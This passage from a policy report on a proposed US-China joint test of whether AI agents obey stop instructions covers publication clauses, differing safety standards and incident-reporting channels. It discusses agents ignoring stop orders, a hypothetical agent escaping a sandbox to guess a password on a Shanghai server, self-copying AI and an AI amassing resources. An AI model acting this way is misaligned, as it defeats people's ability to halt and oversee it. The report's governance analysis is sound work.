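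Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, used this option in the first, interim edition. A page at the end of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024) records his concern that its tone was "excessively negative" and could weaken its influence on policymakers. He also considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Readers could see what he objected to, and his objections didn't hold up the report.

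The British government wrote these rules for the first report and planned to review them before any later one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest full edition, has much the same division of power. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and the panel gave only technical feedback. Companies could also comment, although they had been excluded from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.

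Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. The countries include China, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, France and Germany. The United States did not nominate anyone, although a Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the interim edition. Bengio said the US government commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. It's unclear whether it objected to the content or was withdrawing from international bodies.

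The 29 countries that back the report do so by nominating an adviser, and they don't necessarily share the views in the text, according to its disclaimer. Panel members also promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page. Because the United States is absent, the country with most of the leading developers has no official advocate for the report. Its absence didn't stop publication, but it could have if every government had needed to approve the text.

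These rules work well for a review of public research, which contains few secrets. But in a joint test, each government will want the final say over its own classified information, and two rival institutes are unlikely to agree on a chair with Bengio's powers.

### A veto or a right to delay?

A mutual veto means that neither institute can publish without the other's consent. A right to delay lets either institute hold a paper back for a fixed time to ask for changes, after which the other may publish. Britain and the United States had something close to a mutual veto over fusion results in 1957, while the Corson panel proposed a right to delay.

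A veto makes it easier for a nervous government to sign and can prevent a dangerous, irreversible release. It can also make the published record misleading even if every published number is true. Suppose the American agents really fail to stop in 6% of scenarios and the Chinese agents in 11%, and the institutes run many rounds of the test with 200 scenarios each. Suppose either side vetoes any round in which its own agents look worse by 3 points or more. With the standard error of 2.8 points from the earlier calculation, only about 23% of rounds would be published. The average gap in those rounds would be about 1.4 points, so readers would conclude that the agents were almost equally obedient.

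Under a Chinese veto, the American institute could also lose its export-control exemption for research that scientists are free to publish. A right to delay publication avoids most of these problems, provided that neither side can renew the delay, because an institute that could keep renewing a 30-day delay would have a veto.

The best arrangement is probably a right to delay publication, with a narrow veto for each government over its own secrets. The agreement should require each government to decide before the first run which kinds of result it would classify, so that it can't declare a score secret because it is bad. Reagan's directive applies the same principle to research grants. If a government says it would classify its AI agents' overall failure rate, the institutes should test a different model.

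### The clauses

Before publishing, each institute sends the other its draft and the data behind it. The other has 30 days to comment and is taken to consent if it doesn't reply. The developer sees the parts about its own model at the same time and may correct errors, but can't demand changes to the findings.

An institute may ask for a passage to be removed only if it contains classified information, personal data, a trade secret that the owner identified before the test, a test scenario still in use, or instructions that would help someone cause serious harm. It may not ask because the passage is embarrassing. The request must specify the passage and the reason. The published paper should mark each removal and note any that could change how readers understand the result.

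The institutes may disagree about whether a passage is dangerous, which is a different question from whether it is one side's secret. For the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an advisory council that would aim for consensus but could approve a report or amend its wording by a two-thirds majority. With only two voters, that rule would give each a veto, so a third is needed to break a tie. Each institute could name one expert, and those two could choose a third from another country before the test begins. The disputed passage would stay out until the three decide, while the rest of the paper would appear on time. The losing side could add a short note of dissent, as Seoighe did.

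The institutes publish a list of planned rounds before the rounds start. They report every round, including those in which they found no difference and those that broke down. If one institute refuses to help write the report, the other may publish alone.

**Authorship.** Medical journals usually require every author to approve the final version. In a joint project, this would let a government block a paper by telling one employee to withhold approval. The agreement should allow the paper to appear under the names of those who approve it, and the paper should thank the others only if they agree. One way to divide the credit is to list the steering committee, lead writers and contributors separately, with each person's employer, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), the group behind the Singapore Consensus, do. The third joint test report lists 70 contributors without employers, which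 gives staff a little more protection if the project loses political support.

Each side keeps the inventions it brought and owns what its own staff invent. Joint inventions are harder because the two countries' laws differ. In the United States, a co-owner of a patent can normally license it without the other's consent and keep the fees. In China, a co-owner can grant ordinary licences alone but must share the fees, unless the owners have agreed otherwise. The agreement should set one rule for both countries.

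Publishing before applying for a patent can also destroy the right to one. The United States gives inventors a year after publication to apply, but China allows only narrow exceptions. Either government may need to check an invention for secrets before its owner applies abroad. Any patent application should therefore fit within the review period, so that it doesn't become another way to delay publication. For test software, it would be simpler to agree in advance on release under an open licence.

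The institutes should publish the Chinese and English versions of each report at the same hour and give them equal status. Japan AISI announced the earlier joint test reports in Japanese and English but linked to the reports in English. That was reasonable among partners, but if rivals published the Chinese version a week after the English one, newspapers would already have decided what the results meant. The institutes should agree on translations of the main terms before testing. If the two versions still conflict, the test plan and shared data table determine what the result was.

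### Publishing the stop-instruction test

The table sets out a possible timetable. Day 0 is the day on which both institutes receive the scores.

| Material | Release |
|---|---|
| Test plan, software and scenario hashes | Before the first run |
| Overall failure rates, with counts of broken and halted runs | Day 60 |
| Opened scenarios and their transcripts | Day 60, except parts that show how to trigger an unfixed weakness |
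| How to trigger a weakness | Day 90, or up to 30 days later if the developer has set a date for the fix |
| Unopened scenarios | When the institutes stop using them |

The overall rate can be published before the details because it gives an attacker very little help. Someone who reads that an agent ignored 11% of stop orders still doesn't know which ones. Once the institutes retire the unopened scenarios, anyone can check their texts against the published hashes.

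Suppose the Chinese developer's agent does badly. The developer and the two institutes receive the draft on day 0, and the developer has until day 30 to point out mistakes. If it claims that the test software crashed in some of the failed runs, the institutes check the logs and correct the count wherever the claim is right. The three experts settle any dispute about dangerous passages by day 50. On day 60 the institutes publish the rates, their margins of error and the developer's reply. A 5-point gap from 200 scenarios a side may be due to chance, and the institutes should note this next to the percentages in the summary in both languages. An American developer with a bad result would get the same deadlines and the same space to reply.

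The deadline for publishing a weakness works less well if the model's weights are public. A company can repair an agent on its own servers for every customer at once, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The first trials would use public models, so this problem would come up early. For those models, the three experts could keep the exact trigger out of print after day 90. The institutes would then publish only the type of failure and send the details to the organisations known to run the model. The Chinese institute would again need permission to send those details abroad.

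## Whose safety standards apply, and which incidents must be reported?

The two institutes can publish failure rates of 6% and 11% without agreeing on whether either rate is acceptable. Judging them requires a safety standard, and the United States, the European Union and China have set rather different ones. The two governments would also have to agree on which accidents are serious enough to report.

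### How the standards differ

Most standards for advanced AI rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards apply. A complete standard also specifies how to test for the ability, what a developer must do when its model reaches the threshold, and who can enforce this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules, including one from the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

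| Standard | Capability thresholds | Tests | When a model crosses a threshold | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Each developer defines tiers, at least one of them beyond current models | Evaluations for weapons, cyberattack, loss-of-control and manipulation risks, with lighter ones at set points | The developer applies the safeguards in its own framework | Voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way of complying with the EU's AI Act |
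| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Each large developer sets and publishes its own | Those in the developer's framework | The developer must do what its framework promises | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York |
| China's measures on generative AI services, 2023 | None for catastrophic abilities | A security assessment before release, mainly of content, fairness and reliability | A service that fails can't launch | Binding for public services that could influence opinion |
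| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated September 2025 | Grades risk by use, scale and level of intelligence | General recommendations | General recommendations | Guidance only |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework, July 2025 | "Yellow lines" for early warning, "red lines" for unacceptable risk | Before development, before release and afterwards | More safeguards at a yellow line, possible limits on development or release at a red line | Voluntary |

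The EU code and the two American laws mostly let developers set their own thresholds. One American company could add safeguards when its agent ignores 5% of stop orders, another could wait until 10%, and both might be within the law. A joint project therefore has no single American limit to adopt, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law that might create one.

China's binding rules are stricter in one respect, because a service must pass an assessment before it reaches the public. A national standard from April 2025, which is only recommended, covers 31 categories of risk and includes numerical pass marks. But these rules mostly concern what a model writes. China's provisions on weapons and loss of control are in the voluntary documents, so a Chinese institute would find no official answer on what to do about an agent that ignores 11% of stop orders.

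Voluntary rules also have a mixed record. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3 of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations. Of the twenty companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Companies can also change a framework after publishing it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A joint protocol that relies on a company's policy should therefore cite a dated version.

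The standards differ more in legal form than in what they cover. The EU code, the American laws and both Chinese frameworks all cover loss of control, which the EU code describes as humans being unable to reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. The stop-instruction test would produce evidence relevant to all of them.

Testing methods are also converging. For biological risks, the Shanghai framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two benchmarks American researchers developed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations of extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's. This is one person's impression, but Clark had little reason to flatter a Chinese competitor.

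### Company safety policies and China's emergency system

Chinese officials already include AI accidents in their emergency planning. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as a danger that needs monitoring. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a guide that applies the four phases of emergency work in China's emergency law to generative AI.

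Zhang and colleagues show how the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could fit into this system. The four phases would then work roughly as follows:

1. Prevention and preparedness. The developer writes down its thresholds and safeguards before any model reaches them, and sets up a line to the authorities.
2. Monitoring and early warning. It tests its models at set intervals and watches for suspicious requests, while data centres look for AI systems that are copying themselves.
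3. Response and rescue. It restricts access to a dangerous model and reports the incident.
4. Recovery and reconstruction. It investigates without assigning blame, updates its policy and rehearses past incidents.

Company policies contribute most to prevention and monitoring. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to have such policies and to evaluate their models for catastrophic risks. Because most of these researchers work at Chinese universities and they present the idea as an extension of existing Chinese practice, officials may find it easier to accept than a proposal from abroad.

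The match works well as an outline, but the two systems measure different things. TC260's guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, while a company policy grades what a model *could* do. An agent that ignored every stop order in a test might far exceed a company's threshold without having caused an incident. Regulators would have to decide which level of response each threshold requires, because the phases don't specify it.

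A recent case suggests Chinese regulators will act before a catastrophe. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete e-mails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor such agents and shut them down when they behaved abnormally. That advice works only if the agents do shut down, so the results of the stop-instruction test would be useful to Chinese regulators.

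### Three ways to join different standards

To illustrate what the options would involve, suppose American rules required extra safeguards for any agent that ignored more than 5% of stop orders, while Chinese rules required them only above 10%. Neither country has such a rule.

Under a common rule, both countries would adopt the same limit, perhaps 8%, with the same test and the same response. Developers would have one standard to meet. But the governments would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and neither could change the limit alone when the technology changed. The United States has no federal limit and China has only voluntary ones, so a common rule is the least realistic option for now.

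Under mutual recognition, each country would keep its own limit but accept test results from the other. If the American institute measured a failure rate of 6%, the Chinese institute would use that figure without repeating the test. The agent would pass in China and need more safeguards in the United States. An OECD system for chemicals has worked this way since 1981. Governments accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed methods, but each government decides for itself whether to allow a chemical.

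Accepting results would also avoid some arguments over chance. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 8% and both countries set the limit at 10%. In a test of 200 independent scenarios, it would still exceed the limit about 12% of the time. If both institutes tested it separately, the probability that one passed it and the other failed it would be

$$2 \times 0.12 \times 0.88 \approx 0.21$$

so two honest institutes would disagree about this agent in roughly one case in five.

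Mutual recognition requires a lot of trust in the other side's laboratories. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they didn't start doing so until 2017. For AI, the institutes would need a shared test plan, visits to each other's sites and occasional retests. They would also have to tell each other whenever they changed their software.

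The United States and China already have an arrangement like this for aircraft. Under procedures that took effect in 2017, each country's regulator can rely on much of the other's safety approval work. But China still makes its own safety decisions. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, it grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did, and cleared it to fly again about a year after the American regulator. Manufacturers in each country wanted the procedures because they hoped to sell aircraft in the other. Leading American AI developers don't offer their models in China, so they have much less reason to push for mutual recognition.

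A shared minimum standard is the least demanding option. The two countries might agree that developers must test agents before release and add safeguards if the agents ignore more than 15% of stop orders. Either country could set stricter rules, and neither would have to rely on the other's tests. However, negotiators may set the minimum so low that it changes nothing. In this example, both countries' agents would already meet it.

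The two institutes could combine a shared minimum with mutual recognition. Their governments would agree only that developers must test whether agents stop, and must disclose how often they do. The institutes would accept each other's figures once a trial on a public model had shown that their set-ups matched. Each government would set its own limit.

### Standards as a competitive weapon

Each country has reason to distrust the other's standards. In 2003 China ordered that wireless devices sold there use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Only about two dozen Chinese companies had the encryption details, so foreign manufacturers would have had to share designs with one of them to keep selling there. China suspended the order in 2004 after American objections.

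The American example is at least as awkward. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency had built a hidden weakness into it, and NIST withdrew the method. The American AI safety institute is part of NIST, so a Chinese engineer would have good reason to read the institute's test software closely.

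AI standards could be unfair in less obvious ways. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would affect Chinese companies most, because they release so many models for anyone to download. A threshold based on the computing power used for training would probably affect more American models. The R Street Institute warns that if the United States volunteers to limit its AI companies, other nations can use this to catch up. The Chinese charge that American safety policy is a disguised blockade reflects the same fear of losing ground to a rival.

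A rule can favour one side and still be justified. A limit on openly released models, for example, could be justified because such models cannot be recalled. The negotiators could ask for a written technical reason for each rule and test the draft on models from both countries before adopting it. If a rule affected only one side's models, they would have to explain why or look for another rule that reduced the same risk. An expiry date would also help, because a state that benefited from a rule would need the other's consent to renew it.

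### What is undecided about the incident channel

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September still has no public rules on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what a notice would contain. Bessent said in November that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said what should happen after a notice. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says that the White House gave no starting date.

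The Shenzhen summit doesn't seem to have settled these questions. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, while the United States had not yet published its own.

Experts have proposed different thresholds. Technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

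An agent entered parts of an Australian health data service, but OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached any individual patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a notice, while Chan's probably wouldn't have.

Triolo's threshold suits agents better, because the owner of a computer system can't tell at first whether an intrusion is an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same Straits Times article, doubts that either government could currently assure the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack. A low threshold will produce more notices, but the channel could handle some faster than others.

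In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado propose reserving international escalation for incidents that countries have to contain or respond to together. They add that a series of smaller incidents may qualify as a pattern, and that a trigger is useless unless someone has the data to tell when it has been met. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the U.S. and Chinese governments agree on a way to define urgent safety concerns.

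Triolo suggests that the channel's technical staff could work from the existing safety institutes or from new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both countries' leaders should hear quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The technical staff would therefore need a way to reach a senior official at any hour.

The channel should carry questions and warnings about other parties' models, as well as reports on a state's own. A 2024 article in Lawfare describes a scenario in which China learns that a leading laboratory in a third country has trained an AI system that is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither Washington nor Beijing would own the model, so a duty to report only one's own models would not cover it. The two governments might have only minutes to talk.

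### Reporting at home comes first

A government can't pass on an incident that nobody has reported to it. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more demanding system, in which developers would make a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model, notify a government agency of incidents, and then revise their safety procedures with that agency.

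Existing reporting deadlines vary widely. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will give them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Under the EU code, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. China's cybersecurity rules set shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report larger incidents, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour.

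The American reports go to state officials, but the federal government would operate the channel to Beijing. If a developer took the full 72 hours that New York allows and officials in Albany and Washington then took another day, China would hear about the incident after four days.

A breakout from the stop-instruction test might not have to be reported to the Californian authorities. Under California's law, loss of control of a model counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but not in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. An agent that only read files on a stranger's server could fall outside both definitions.

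Few countries seem well prepared for such incidents. In a November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries (at most seven) have stable reporting arrangements. It assessed each country on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most did better on setting up institutions than on evaluation and verification. It also found clear gaps in exchanging risk information across borders and in joint exercises.

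The writing group came from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference and from Chinese institutions, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng Yi of that institute led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. The report presents its results as scholarly judgements, explicitly not as a ranking. A study of public documents will miss confidential arrangements, so the true number may be somewhat higher. But the report's main finding doesn't make any government look good, including China's, and Triolo makes much the same point from the American side.

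### Chernobyl and the unanswered hotlines

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government didn't announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it.

The convention settles, at least in outline, each question that the AI channel leaves open. A state must give notice if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. It must notify the states at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency "forthwith". It gives the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by whatever it knows about the cause, the amount released and where the material is heading. Every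 member names a contact point available around the clock. A state may provide information in confidence, and it must answer an affected state's questions promptly as far as is reasonably practicable.

The main weaknesses of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident are that it requires notice "forthwith" without setting a deadline, and that nobody can force a state to give notice. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied any accident. Neighbouring countries could at least measure the radiation, but an AI agent can enter a foreign network without leaving any sign of who launched it. A channel for reporting AI incidents would therefore depend more on the honesty of the state that knows what happened.

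The United States and China have had hotlines for decades, but *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes how they failed in crises. Calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link, which requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China did not use it when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. The proposal concludes that AI needs its own channel, partly because the people on the existing lines lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means.

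In 1999 Beijing was too angry to talk, so expertise wouldn't have helped. Written notices are less vulnerable to such breakdowns because they arrive whether or not anyone wants to talk. Since 1988, American and Soviet (now Russian) officials have exchanged written notices about matters such as missile tests through centres staffed day and night. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches. Routine use probably helped, since neither side had to make a political decision about each notice.

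Regular meetings can support the notices. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on US-China military talks about safety at sea. They think such talks last if they are regular and narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. But the maritime talks have been only a partial success, because China broke them off after Pelosi's visit and didn't resume them until 2024.

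Incidents with military AI may belong in a separate reporting channel, since engineers at a civilian institute couldn't explain, for example, what a drone swarm was doing in the South China Sea. The Chinese and US governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### A notice for the stop-instruction test

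The two institutes can write a reporting rule into their project agreement without waiting for their governments to finish the channel. Suppose the American institute is testing an American agent on a machine that should have no outside connection. The agent receives an order to stop, finds a connection that someone left open, and logs in to a company's file server in Shanghai. An engineer notices and cuts the network connection.

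The American institute would have four hours from that moment to notify both the Chinese institute and its own government. If the agent might still have access to the server, the notice should go out immediately with whatever facts are available. The Chinese institute would have to acknowledge it within an hour, at any time of day, even if it had nothing to add. The Americans would send an update after 24 hours and a full account within 30 days. A first notice might look like this:

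| Item | Facts required | Facts that may be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Time | First contact at 14:10, last at 14:16, Coordinated Universal Time | The schedule of other runs |
| Source | The two internet addresses the agent used | The location and layout of the test site |
| Target | A file server at a company in Shanghai | Nothing |
| Actions | The agent guessed a password and listed 300 files. We have found no changes so far. | The full transcript and the test scenario |
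| Status | We cut the connection at 14:16 and have found no copies of the agent elsewhere. | How our security systems work |
| Intent | No member of staff ordered or expected the contact. | Names of staff |
| Request | Please block both addresses and keep the server's logs. | Nothing |
| Contact | A duty engineer, available at all hours in English and Chinese | The engineer's private details |

A notice does not need to include the model's weights or the developer's training methods. If the agent used an unknown flaw in the server's software instead of a guessed password, the American institute should describe the flaw so that the company can fix it, but should not explain how the agent found it. A Chinese institute in the same position might need permission, because China limits what researchers may tell foreigners about unpublished flaws.

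The agreement should also copy the EU code's principle that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Attempts that the security systems blocked don't need an urgent notice, but the institutes could exchange a monthly count of them. That would reveal patterns and give the contact points regular practice.

An attacker could send the same notice as a cover story, so the Chinese side shouldn't simply believe it. But it can compare the times, addresses and actions with the server's own logs. The notice is also evidence in itself if attackers rarely send one. Suppose Chinese officials who find the intrusion think there is a 30% chance that it was deliberate. Suppose also that the other side would send an accurate notice within four hours after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. When a notice arrives, the probability of an attack falls to

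$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.05$$

If no notice arrives, the same reasoning raises it to about 66%. Once both sides expect notices, an institute that failed to spot a breakout would look much more like an attacker than it does today. The institutes should therefore test whether they can detect a breakout before they promise to report one.
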